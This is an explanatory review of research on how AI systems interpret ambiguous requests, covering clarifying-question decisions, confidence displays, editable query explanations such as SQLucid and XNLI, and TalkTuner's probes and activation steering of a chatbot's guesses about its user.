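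Su and Cardie suspect that training discourages models from asking questions because it rewards answers that people rate as helpful, but they didn't test this. The models they used were also fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models still mostly answer before asking clarifying questions. Dutta and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, with a simulated user who had a fixed set of preferences and revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Depending on the test, 19% to 38% of these two models' conversations contained no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions.

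Every request in these tests was ambiguous, and the researchers paired each one with every user who might have sent it. The database test turned 1,141 requests into 2,689 conversations, so a system that never asks can guess right in at most 42% of them. GPT-5.4 guessed right in 36%. Guessing should work better in ordinary use, where some readings are much more common than others.

The same test shows what happens when developers tell GPT-5.4 to ask more:

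| Instructions to GPT-5.4 on database requests | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Average length in turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 3.3 | 17% |
| Ask if eight sampled interpretations disagree enough | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Follow guidance based on past mistakes | 0.68 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 45% |

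Telling the model to ask prevented more than half of the wrong assumptions but produced about one repeated question per conversation. The same instruction worked better on requests for charts, where it raised the clean share from 20% to 30%. The entropy rule barely changed anything, which would make sense if the model's samples usually agree on one interpretation. The guidance in the last row came from a review of 600 conversations drawn from the same tests, so it may help less outside those tests.

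According to *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), most models, especially smaller ones, ask too few clarifying questions as a conversation gets longer. Reasoning models did not consistently do better than others.

### When to act and when to ask

If a system had a reliable estimate of the chance that its interpretation is right, deciding whether to ask would be simple. Call that chance *p*, the cost of acting on a wrong interpretation *L*, and the cost of a question *C*. The system should

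`ask when (1 − p) × L > C`

Suppose a wrong list wastes 20 minutes of the manager's time and answering a question takes her one minute. At *p* = 0.90, acting without asking wastes two minutes on average, so the system should ask. At *p* = 0.97, it wastes 0.6 minutes on average, so the system should go ahead. The break-even point is 0.95. If a mistake would waste a working day of 480 minutes, the break-even point rises to 0.998, and the system should ask about nearly everything.

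If the system reports 0.97 but the true figure is 0.85, it still goes ahead, and the manager loses an average of three minutes per request instead of 0.6. Over 100 such requests she loses 300 minutes, whereas answering questions would have taken her 100. The rule is the same, so the extra 200 minutes come entirely from the bad estimate.

The rule assumes that asking settles the matter. It won't if the system asks whether "best" means revenue or number of orders when its mistake is about the dates, or if the manager has never thought about refunds and picks an option at random. If a question clears up only a share *q* of the misinterpretations, the condition becomes

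`q × (1 − p) × L > C`

When *q* is one half, the break-even point falls from 0.95 to 0.90, so a system that asks poor questions should ask fewer of them.

Going ahead while displaying the interpretation is a third option. The earlier invented example had a display that repaired about 34% of misinterpretations, and reading it might take ten seconds. Leaving out the time spent on corrections and any correct interpretations that she spoils, the average costs in minutes are:

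| True chance that the interpretation is right | Act without a display | Act and display | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When the system is right 97% of the time, the display saves about as much time as it takes to read. It is more useful when the system is overconfident. If the system's stated confidence is 97% but it is right only 85% of the time, the display reduces the average time lost from 3.0 minutes to 2.1, even if the system doesn't detect that its estimate is wrong.

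### What people do with a stated confidence

Most user studies concern confidence in an answer or a piece of advice, not in the meaning of a request. The most encouraging evidence comes from an aviation study. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

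The labels in the 2024 vehicle experiment brought no such benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* offers a likely reason. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low, so pilots would have done better by doing the opposite of low-confidence advice. Some pilots reported doing this, although it meant rejecting the advice even when it was right. The vehicle aid was right 60% of the time when its confidence was lower, so anyone who rejected all of that advice would have done worse.

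A displayed interpretation will usually resemble the vehicle aid. If a system estimates a 25% chance that the manager means revenue and a 75% chance that they mean number of orders, it should display number of orders. With two possible readings, the displayed one will always have at least a 50% chance of being right by the system's own estimate. With three or more, it may have less, but rejecting it doesn't tell the manager which of the others to choose.

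People also struggle to combine a graded score with their own judgement. In Bartlett and McCarley (2017), *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its verdict with a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. The aid raised their d′, the measure of how well people tell two things apart, by 0.48. Another group, who saw the verdict without the rating, gained 0.55. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the ratings helped. The group who saw the ratings had a d′ about 1.06 below what they could have achieved by weighing them properly.

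Nobody had told the participants how the ratings were distributed, so a rating of 2.14 may have meant little to them. But *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) also tested clearer formats (likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, and verbal and visual expressions of confidence), and performance was similar with all of them.

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each was right. With the models' normal explanations, people generally overestimated accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from the explanations.

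People were much more confident in an answer when its explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure", with "I am somewhat sure" in between. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't make people better at recognising right answers. The same could happen when a system shows how it interpreted a request. A paragraph about why "best" means revenue may persuade a manager without giving her anything more to check.

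The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, to simulate a system that states its confidence accurately. People's estimates of how likely the model was to be right were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it across these experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

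The manager knows whether she meant revenue, so a warning that prompts her to reread the restatement could help her more than it helped people answering exam questions, as long as she checks it against what she meant.

A confidence label helps a user very little if it only makes her more suspicious. In a hypothetical set of 100 interpretations labelled "60% confident", 60 are right. Without the label, she accepts 90% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, which makes 74 good decisions. With it, she accepts 80% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones. She now catches 27 errors instead of 20 but rejects 12 good interpretations instead of six, for a total of about 75 good decisions. Her d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes right interpretations from wrong ones, is 1.28 in both cases. Because all 100 interpretations have the same label, it can't help her decide which 40 are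 wrong.

### A score, a marked word or a list

To catch more errors without rejecting more good interpretations, she needs to know what to check. These three displays could come from the same estimates:

| Display | What the manager sees | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | "Top two customers by total order value, 1 July to 30 September. 65% confident." | Finding the doubtful part and thinking of an alternative |
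| Marked phrase | The same sentence, with "total order value" underlined as uncertain | Thinking of an alternative |
| Alternative readings | "Best by: total order value / number of orders" | Choosing, or noticing that neither option fits |

A marked phrase helps the manager detect an error, and a list also helps the manager correct it by supplying words they might not have found. The experiments with pilots, dots and exam questions don't test this advantage, because participants received a score or phrase for the whole answer.

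Both displays can mislead. An underlined "total order value" may suggest that the system is confident about the dates, when it may only have failed to consider the fiscal year. Lists are often incomplete. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 find the answers to 96 ambiguous database requests and compared them with the reference answers that it could reach when told which interpretation to use. Its answers matched the reference answers exactly for only about one request in eight, whether it listed them in one go or used CircleClar. Some mismatches may be due to gaps in the reference answers, but a list still needs a "something else" option.

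The number of combinations is easier to manage. Dutta and colleagues break an ambiguous request into separate decisions, each with its own possible answers. The manager would then make three choices between two options instead of choosing among eight complete lists.

Separate estimates also show which question is worth asking. Suppose the system is 70% sure about "best", 95% sure about the quarter and 97% sure about refunds. If the estimates are accurate and the choices independent, its chance of being right about everything is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 65%. Asking about "best" raises that to 92%, which takes the manager one minute and saves her 5.5 minutes on average. Asking about the quarter as well would raise it to 97% but save only 0.97 minutes, slightly less than the minute it takes. The system should ask what she means by "best" and show the dates in the restatement, where she can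 correct them.

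## Correcting a displayed interpretation: database, programming and robot interfaces

Showing the manager the dates is useful only if she can change them and the query changes to match. Database interfaces suit this best because the query is explicit, the database runs it as written, and a designer can let people edit it in English. Tools that draw charts or write small programs are nearly as suitable. Most of the systems researchers have tested this way use models from before 2025, so their accuracy figures are outdated, but comparisons between interfaces that use the same model remain more relevant.

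### "First quarter" read as January

Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, explain their system with an invented user, a social scientist called Alice. She wants to know which airport had the most flights to the top destination in the first quarter of 2022. The correction then goes like this:

1. A model turns the question into SQL, and a program with fixed grammar rules translates each clause into an English step. The first group of steps finds the most popular destination, and the second finds the airport with the most flights there.
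2. Alice doesn't understand a step that merges two tables, so she clicks on it and sees the merged table. To produce it, SQLucid builds a temporary query from the steps up to that point and runs it on the whole database.
3. She notices that one step keeps only the records from January and that no step mentions the year.
4. She changes "January" to "between January and March" and adds a step for 2022.
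5. A second model turns the edited steps into SQL clauses, which SQLucid merges into the old query.
6. Alice gets a different airport and a new list of steps, checks them and accepts the result.

In SQL, the change would be roughly this:

```sql
-- before
WHERE month = 1

-- after
WHERE month BETWEEN 1 AND 3 AND year = 2022
```

The rest of the query can stay as it was. If Alice had reworded her question instead, the first model would have written a whole new query, which might have fixed the dates but added a mistake elsewhere. The second model makes mistakes too. It produced exactly the expected clause 90.6% of the time, so two edits would both match about 82% of the time, although a clause can differ from the expected one and still be right.

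The example also shows, presumably by accident, how a user can check the steps carefully and still miss an error. Alice's edits make the first group of steps find the most popular destination of early 2022. The second group still has no date, so it counts flights to that destination from the whole database. That is a possible reading of her question, but she probably wanted only the flights from the same quarter. As with the refunds in the manager's query, every step she reads looks sensible, but a step is missing.

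### What people achieved with editable steps

In the main experiment, 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL, used three tools for ten minutes each, with eight tasks per tool. Tian and colleagues gave all three tools the same model and similar screens. One of the other tools, MISP, gives users multiple-choice questions about the parts of the query where the model's confidence is low. The third, from *DIY* by Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, shows which words in the question correspond to which parts of the query, explains the query, and runs it on a small sample of the data so that users can check the answer by hand. Narechania, Fourney and colleagues watched 12 people use it in an exploratory study.

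| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users correct the query | Answer multiple-choice questions | Change words in drop-down menus | Rewrite, add or delete steps in English |
| Tasks finished, out of 8 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of finished tasks that were right | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Tasks right, out of 8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Average confidence in the query, out of 7 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

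People finished a task when they thought the query was right, so a wrong query in a finished task was one they had accepted. This happened in a third of finished tasks with DIY and 15% with SQLucid. People's confidence rose along with their accuracy, which did not happen with the placebo sliders.

SQLucid's users didn't need to know SQL. Those who had never used it got 5.4 tasks right on average, compared with 5.9 for those who wrote it fluently, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An exact English translation seems to have been enough for people to check and correct a query they couldn't read.

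With all three tools, the model's first query was right about half the time. If that was also true of the tasks people finished, users repaired about 70% of the wrong queries with SQLucid, about a third with DIY and about an eighth with MISP. These figures are probably overestimates, because people could skip difficult tasks and some ran out of time.

When a model fails half the time, users also have good reason to read each step, and they have few correct queries to spoil by making them wrong. By the earlier break-even formula, SQLucid's users would have had to spoil about three quarters of the correct queries before the interface did more harm than good. If a newer system misinterprets only 5% of requests and users repair the same share of those errors, the break-even point falls to under 4% of correct queries.

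The study provides little evidence of how often people spoiled a correct query by editing it. Tian and colleagues report that in 48% of tasks the first query was right and nobody edited the steps, in 47% it was wrong and took an average of 1.8 edits to fix, and in the remaining 5% people reworded the question or skipped the task. These categories add up to 100% without including any spoiled queries, but they can't be exact because they also leave out the finished tasks that ended up wrong.

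Other experiments support the same conclusion, but in less detail. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, tested SQLucid's predecessor on several datasets and with 24 people, and report that it performed better than several leading systems. Su and colleagues built an interface for web services that lets users correct each small prediction separately, and compared it with a version that didn't allow this. People using the interactive version succeeded more often, took less time and were more satisfied.

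According to Tian and colleagues, an earlier comparison by Ning and colleagues found that MISP, DIY and a tool that draws queries as diagrams had no statistically significant advantage over writing SQL by hand. Participants had trouble understanding the generated queries and giving feedback on them. Users can't add a missing clause through drop-down menus or multiple-choice questions, so SQLucid accepts free text.

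Charts raise the same difficulty, because a chart may not show the choices that produced it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *XNLI*, first had nine data analysts explore a film database by typing requests for charts, without an explanation of how the tool interpreted them. One kind of mistake was to treat the word "high" as part of a film's title, so a request about films with high takings would return only films with "high" in their titles.

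The researchers then reviewed the results with the analysts and collected 80 that were not what the analysts had wanted. The analysts could locate the problem in 48 of these and fix 30 of those by rewording their requests. Estimates of what people can do without a display are rare, and this one may be too favourable because the researchers had already explained how the tool produced the charts. Even so, more than a third of the problems the analysts located remained unfixed, which suggests that people can locate an error without knowing what to type instead.

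The XNLI system shows how it interpreted each request, highlights the words it relied on, and adds controls for changing the interpretation and hints for rewording. Twelve people used it to reproduce charts they were given and succeeded in 96% of tasks, compared with 81% using a version without these features. They were also slightly faster, at 540 seconds compared with 600, but that difference could be due to chance.

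### Display without editing

In most of these studies, the better tool changed both what people saw and what they could do about it. XNLI added explanations, controls and hints together. SQLucid's users read and edited the steps, while MISP's users could do neither. A designer can't tell from such results whether the display or the editing helped.

Four comparisons come closer to separating the two. In *Insights of a Usability Study for KBQA Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Lewis, Mo and colleagues, 2024), 48 crowdworkers queried a large collection of facts through a system that breaks each question into smaller ones. In *Grounding with Structure* (Do, Brachman and colleagues, 2024), 80 people with little programming experience tried to automate office tasks by describing them in a sentence. In *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (Perlmutter,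 Kernfeld and Cakmak), 20 people gave spoken commands to a household robot. The fourth is a second SQLucid study with eight people.

| Study | Available in both conditions | Added in one condition | Result without and with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | The smaller questions and their answers | A way to edit the smaller questions | 16% and 59% of answers right |
| Do and colleagues | A diagram of the program, and a box for rewording the request | The system's own sentence, as a form to edit | 23% and 63% of tasks successful |
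| Perlmutter and colleagues | A spoken restatement, and the chance to repeat the command | A screen showing what the robot saw, heard and inferred | More accurate and faster commands with the screen |
| Tian and colleagues | Editable steps in English | Highlighted data and intermediate results | 82% and 84% of finished tasks right; 4.9 and 6.4 of 8 tasks finished |

The first row has the only condition in which people saw the interpretation but couldn't correct it. They could only say that it was wrong, so the 16% mostly measures how often the system was right to begin with. Correction is necessary, as one would expect, but the comparison can't show what the display contributed, because no condition let people reword the original question without seeing the smaller ones.

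The crowdworkers' impressions of the two versions were also mixed. When asked to choose, 70% said the version with editing gave them more confidence in the answers, but 70% said the one without it was easier to use. Their separate ratings of how confident they felt using each version hardly differed, even though one version produced more than three times as many right answers.

The robot study is better evidence for the effect of display alone, because people could rephrase a command but couldn't edit anything on the screen. In every condition, the robot first restated the command, such as to pick up the feather duster, and asked whether that was correct. The screen added a transcript of what the robot had heard, labels on the objects and surfaces it had detected, and a cursor marking its estimate of where the person was pointing. With the screen, people's commands were more accurate, took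 less time and used fewer words.

Participants also changed how they spoke to the robot. Twelve of the 20 used its own labels at least once, as in "Pick up object 72". Pointing contributed to about 30% of commands with the screen and about 10% without it. One participant discovered from the display that the robot had misrecognized "dust" as "does" and so had found no action word in the command. The screen showed people that something had gone wrong, and it evidently also helped them find words and gestures that would work, which is part of correction.

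Everyone used the robot without the screen first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers switched the screen off for the last five commands of each session, and the effect of practice should have carried over to those commands. A virtual-reality headset showing much the same information didn't produce the same gains, and 8 of the 20 people liked the robot best with neither display.

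SQLucid's second study tested whether showing more information helps people who can already edit the steps of a query. All four versions had editable steps in plain English. When the eight participants could also see the highlighted data and intermediate results, they mainly became faster. Their confidence also rose clearly, but their accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. Eight people are too few to rule out a larger benefit, but participants were already nearly as accurate with the plain English steps alone.

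The office-automation study comes closest to testing what editing adds to a display. In the control condition, people typed a sentence, saw a diagram of the resulting program with the recognised words highlighted, and could then revise their sentence. In the most successful condition, the system turned its program back into a sentence it could process, with blanks such as the trigger and the action, and people changed the contents of the blanks. People in that condition also began by naming only the applications they wanted to connect, so the editable sentence may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 63%.

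People succeeded in 35% of tasks with two less structured versions, which let them edit the system's sentence freely. One of these versions offered two sentences at a time, but people made little use of the second. In 83% of the cases where they edited a suggestion, their new sentence was closer to the first. An alternative reading helps only if it is plausible, and the system's second guess was usually much worse than its first.

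People's sense of control didn't closely match their success at the tasks. Those who filled in the form rated their control at 3.75 out of 7, the highest of the four groups, although the researchers had expected the form to feel restrictive. Those who freely edited a single sentence gave the lowest rating, 2.35, even though they completed more tasks than the control group, which gave a rating of 3.05. With 20 people per group, most of these differences are uncertain.

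A cleaner experiment on database queries would need three groups using the same model. The first would see only the results and reword their questions, the second would also see the steps, and the third could also edit them. XNLI's records suggest that the second group might do quite well. People looked at the explanation in 79 of the 95 cases where XNLI produced something unexpected. They then used the controls or hints 42 times, mostly for small changes, and reworded the request on their own 37 times. But they chose the method themselves, so the counts don't show which worked better.

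### Restatements that sound right

SQLucid's translation rules guarantee that each step matches its clause, but not that the clause suits the data. One of its designers tried 100 tasks to see how well an experienced user could do, and got 89 right. Five of the failures came from misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". The English version of the faulty step reads exactly like what the user wants. The intermediate result would probably have revealed the error by being empty, but only if the user had opened it.

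Lewis and colleagues tested whether wording matters by showing the smaller questions in two forms. One followed fixed templates, as in "That entity is/are the country/countries whose official language is what?" In the other, a language model rewrote the template questions to be more fluent. People got the right answer about equally often, in 58% of dialogues with the fluent questions and 57% with the templates. But they seemed satisfied with their answer in 74% of dialogues with the fluent questions, compared with 65% with the templates.

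The researchers conclude that fluent questions are easier to understand, and the rest of their data supports this, since people needed fewer edits for each success. But some of the extra satisfaction was misplaced. Even if we count an answer as right when the correct one is easy to infer from it, people apparently settled for a wrong answer in about 12% of dialogues with the fluent questions and 6% with the templates. The researchers inferred satisfaction mainly from people stopping before they had used all five edits, so some may have just wanted to move on to the next task.

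The awkward templates had the opposite drawback. In 36% of template dialogues with four or more edits, the person had already reached the right answer and kept editing, compared with 21% of such dialogues with fluent questions. The system made this worse because it reproduced a corrected question only if the user typed exactly the same words, so someone who had edited away the right answer might not be able to get it back. The SQLucid study couldn't measure how often users spoiled correct interpretations in this way, but SQLucid keeps a history of edits with an undo button, so users can reverse such mistakes.

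Seven of SQLucid's 30 users asked for a confidence score beside each step, so they would know where to look. A score for each step would avoid the main fault of a single score for the whole query, but it wouldn't help with Alice's missing date, because there would be no step to score.

### When the system misreads the correction

A correction in ordinary language is another request, and the system can misinterpret it too. In one conversation from the office-automation study, a participant had to make a program that searches Slack, a messaging service, for channels related to a problem. The participant typed "show slack channels", and the system interpreted this as an instruction to create a channel. The participant then corrected a different part of the sentence and left "create channel" unchanged. On the next attempt, the participant changed it to "retrieveall channel", which worked.

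The display had shown the misreading both times, but the participant didn't know the system's word for the action. This is why the robot's labels were useful, and why a form with blanks helps less if people don't know what to put in them. A newer language model would probably understand "show", but the manager can still have the same problem if she corrects "best" to "most loyal", which the system might take to mean the oldest accounts.

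Longer exchanges don't necessarily solve the problem. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, people were most successful after one or two edits, and success fell sharply at around four. The extra edits may not have caused the failures, since difficult questions need more of them. Still, after several failed edits, a person is probably better off starting again. The office-automation form had a button for starting again, which ten people used.

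The experiments are also a source of failed corrections. Lewis and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to people asking their own questions. They assigned participants particularly hard questions from a dataset whose questions began as automatic combinations of simpler ones. Crowdworkers often complained that they couldn't tell what a question meant. Someone who misunderstands the assigned question may reject a correct interpretation or accept a wrong one, even if they read the display correctly.

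People didn't improve with practice. Those who completed at least two of the comparisons succeeded in 65% of their first ten dialogues with the full system and 62% of their last ten. Six crowdworkers who had previously done excellent work for the researchers did better than average, getting 63% to 72% of answers right. Simulated users had reached 73.5% in earlier work, though on the whole dataset and not just its harder questions. They had also done better when the system took earlier parts of the dialogue into account, but real people did not. Simulations are therefore a poor guide to how well people will correct a system.

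### Auditing a graph of one's own day

People who describe their own lives know what they meant, so they can't misunderstand an assignment. In *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026), 16 people told a voice assistant about their daily routine so that it could find a good time for a walk. The assistant used gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. As each person spoke, the system extracted events, places and periods of free time and stored them in a graph, with links for relations such as the order of events. The assistant used this graph to choose its next reply.

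After the conversation, the researchers showed each person the graph, a short summary of it, and a diagram of how the assistant had moved between stages of the conversation. People checked the graph node by node and found errors they hadn't noticed while talking. One person had said they started studying at 2pm, but the graph recorded free time from 2pm to 6pm. Another found "office" and "workplace" stored as separate places. A third had described coding, a meeting and a deployment as parts of one project, but the system had treated them as unrelated events.

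These are true misinterpretations, and fluent conversation hid them. Participants praised how natural the assistant sounded more often than they commented on anything else. Its replies showed little of what it had stored, so they had no reason to suspect that it had recorded their afternoon incorrectly.

The graph also helped distinguish two kinds of failure that feel the same to a user. One participant saw that the instructions the system had generated for the assistant captured the context better than the assistant's replies did. The stored interpretation was adequate, but the assistant didn't act on it properly, so correcting the graph would not have helped. In other cases, the assistant kept asking for an answer the person had already given. One participant with a fixed schedule had to answer the same question roughly three times.

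Several participants rejected suggestions for reasons the graph could not represent. For example, an hour can be free but still be a bad time for a walk because the person is tired. The graph did not include energy levels, so checking every node would not have revealed this mistake.

The study has no comparison group and doesn't measure how many errors people caught, how long the checking took or whether corrections improved later suggestions. Researchers sat with the participants and asked them to look for mistakes, and few people would check that thoroughly at home. Even then, some participants considered the remaining errors tolerable. Others wanted to see or edit the graph during the conversation, when a correction could still have changed the assistant's suggestion.

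Jayasiriwardene and colleagues nevertheless recommend hiding the graph from ordinary users, because managing it would take too much effort for an app meant to give brief, well-timed nudges. They suggest short spoken restatements, such as asking whether the user usually walks to the station around 8am. These are much easier to check and to correct by voice. But the system would have to choose which parts of the day to restate, and the participant with the supposedly free afternoon would learn of the error only if the system restated that part of the day.

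## Reading and changing a model's internal representation of the user

The voice assistant stored what it had understood in a graph, so people could inspect it for mistakes. A language model can also infer things about the user, but it keeps no such record. A good answer to "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" depends on who is asking, and the model may guess this from clues in the conversation. That guess becomes part of its interpretation of the request, but the user normally sees only the advice.

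*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot interface that displays the model's guess about the user and lets the user change it. TalkTuner reads and changes the guess through the model's activations rather than by prompting the model.

### How a probe reads and how steering writes

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates the list of activations for every token before passing it on to the next. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open model from Meta that TalkTuner uses, the list has 5,120 numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

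`p = σ(x · θ)`, where `σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))`

Here *x* is the list of activations and *θ* is the list of weights. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit the labels.

To steer the model, they add a second list of numbers, the direction *v*, multiplied by a strength *N*:

`x′ = x + N × v`

The model then continues from *x′* as if it had computed those activations itself. The probe's weights are an obvious choice for *v* because they point towards the property, but a direction that predicts a property does not necessarily change what the model does.

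An invented model with only two activations shows why. The activations are (1, 1) when the model interprets the manager's "best" as revenue and (−1, −1) when it interprets "best" as number of orders. Its later layers use only the first activation to choose between `SUM` and `COUNT`. The second is a by-product, but it tracks the interpretation equally well, so a probe with the weights (0, 4) identifies the interpretation correctly in both cases. The probe gives revenue a probability of σ(4), or 98%, in the first case and 2% in the second.

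If a developer tries to switch the model from revenue to number of orders by subtracting 2 from the second number, the activations become (1, −1) and the probe's reading for revenue falls to 2%. A gauge on the manager's screen would show "number of orders", but the model would still write `SUM`. The model never produces this combination of activations by itself, and in a real model such a combination can have unpredictable effects. Changing both numbers, to (−1, −1), would have switched the model to number of orders.

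### Separate probes for reading and control

Chen and colleagues trained probes for four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked a suitable set of real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. GPT-4 then classified the attributes from the text. Its classifications matched the labels for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't reliably classify education.

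For the *reading probes*, the researchers added to the end of the conversation "I think the gender of this user is" (or the same phrase with another attribute) and used the activations at the last token. For the *control probes*, they used the activations at the end of the user's message, where the model is about to handle the request.

They tested steering on 30 questions per attribute, chosen because the answer might depend on that attribute. For each question, they steered the model in opposite directions, such as towards "female" and "male", and asked GPT-4 which answer was aimed at which kind of user.

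| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes at reading attributes, but they steered better on every attribute. Across 120 questions, the control probes failed three times and the reading probes failed 15 times. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes learned from activations in which the model was preparing for many different tasks, not just naming an attribute. They also plotted the activations for age and found that moving them along the reading probe's direction pushed them outside their usual range, as in the example with two numbers.

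The steering figures are easy to overrate. A judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing, so the baseline is 50%. GPT-4 also judged only which answer suited which stereotype, not whether either answer was good.

The reading accuracies were measured on conversations written by language models, which may express a user's gender more plainly than people do. When the researchers applied the gender probes to comments by 3,044 Reddit users, the reading probe was 85% accurate and the control probe 70%, on a measure where 50% is chance.

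TalkTuner uses the reading probes for its display and the control probes for its buttons. The percentage on the screen and the button beside it therefore rely on different directions in the activations, so one working well doesn't guarantee that the other will.

### Nineteen people and their profiles

Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly students and researchers, for their user study. Participants asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan, using a different interface for each task. The first was an ordinary chat window. The second added a dashboard that showed the model's top guess for each attribute, with a percentage, and updated during the conversation. The third also had arrows that let participants pin an attribute to a chosen value, and the chatbot then rewrote its answer.

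After six turns, the dashboard was right about participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. (The researchers didn't ask about socioeconomic status.) A dashboard that always displayed "adult woman, college-educated" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had a college education, at least 17 were in the "adult" category (18 to 64), and 11 were women. Still, eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had such a picture of them or that it was so accurate.

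Averaged over all turns, the dashboard's accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. It labelled one woman as male after she asked for camping ideas, and another after she wrote that she didn't own any dresses. It also labelled both women as having only some schooling. Chen and colleagues point out that the gap could be due to chance in such a small group. However, the individual mistakes follow familiar stereotypes.

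None of these figures measures fidelity. One man noticed that the dashboard showed him as female and that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The display was wrong about him but apparently right about the model, which is what he needed to know. The researchers saw several such cases. The remaining 22% therefore mixes cases where the model misjudged the user, which a faithful display helps the user discover, with cases where the probe misread the model, which lead the user to correct a mistake the model hasn't made.

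Participants strongly wanted to see the model's representation of them in future (6.11 out of 7) and to use the buttons (6.00). Five said, without being asked, that they preferred the buttons to typing the information into a prompt.

Participants also used the buttons to find out how the chatbot treats other people, a use the designers had only partly foreseen. Nearly half identified biased answers. One participant had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status towards "low" and got eight days. Three found that answers became more detailed when they set gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match who she was.

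This is probably the study's most useful result, because a user can't tell from a single conversation that someone else would have got a longer answer. But it is only suggestive evidence of how the model treats real users. Pinning an attribute shifts the activations by a fixed and fairly large amount, and a person on a low income who simply asks about the Maldives may not cause a similar shift.

### Direct flights that disappeared

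In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A user might have expected cheaper options from that setting, but not a false statement about airline schedules.

Another test question asked for three car brands. With status set to high, the chatbot greeted the user with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" and listed Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. With status set to low, it named no brands and offered tips on choosing a car. GPT-4 could easily have counted that pair as a success because the first answer suits a richer user, even though the second doesn't answer the question.

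These are failures of effect, the fourth condition. Unlike a query, activations have no separate clauses to edit, and changing a direction also changes whatever else in the model depends on it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the four attributes as independent when steering.

The study also didn't measure whether the dashboard got anyone a better outfit, itinerary or exercise plan. Participants rated whether the chatbot's suggestions had improved after they used the buttons, but nobody scored the suggestions against what each person had wanted. Nor did the researchers test whether the button worked better than typing the same information, such as "I'm a man" for the man who kept getting dresses. They give two reasons why it might. A button keeps personal details out of the chat history, and the model may lose track of something the user mentioned ten messages ago.

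### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also compared activation steering with prompting, though for a different purpose. It tested how well each method could make two small Google models work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, one at a time into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

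They also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in a text:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| A direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

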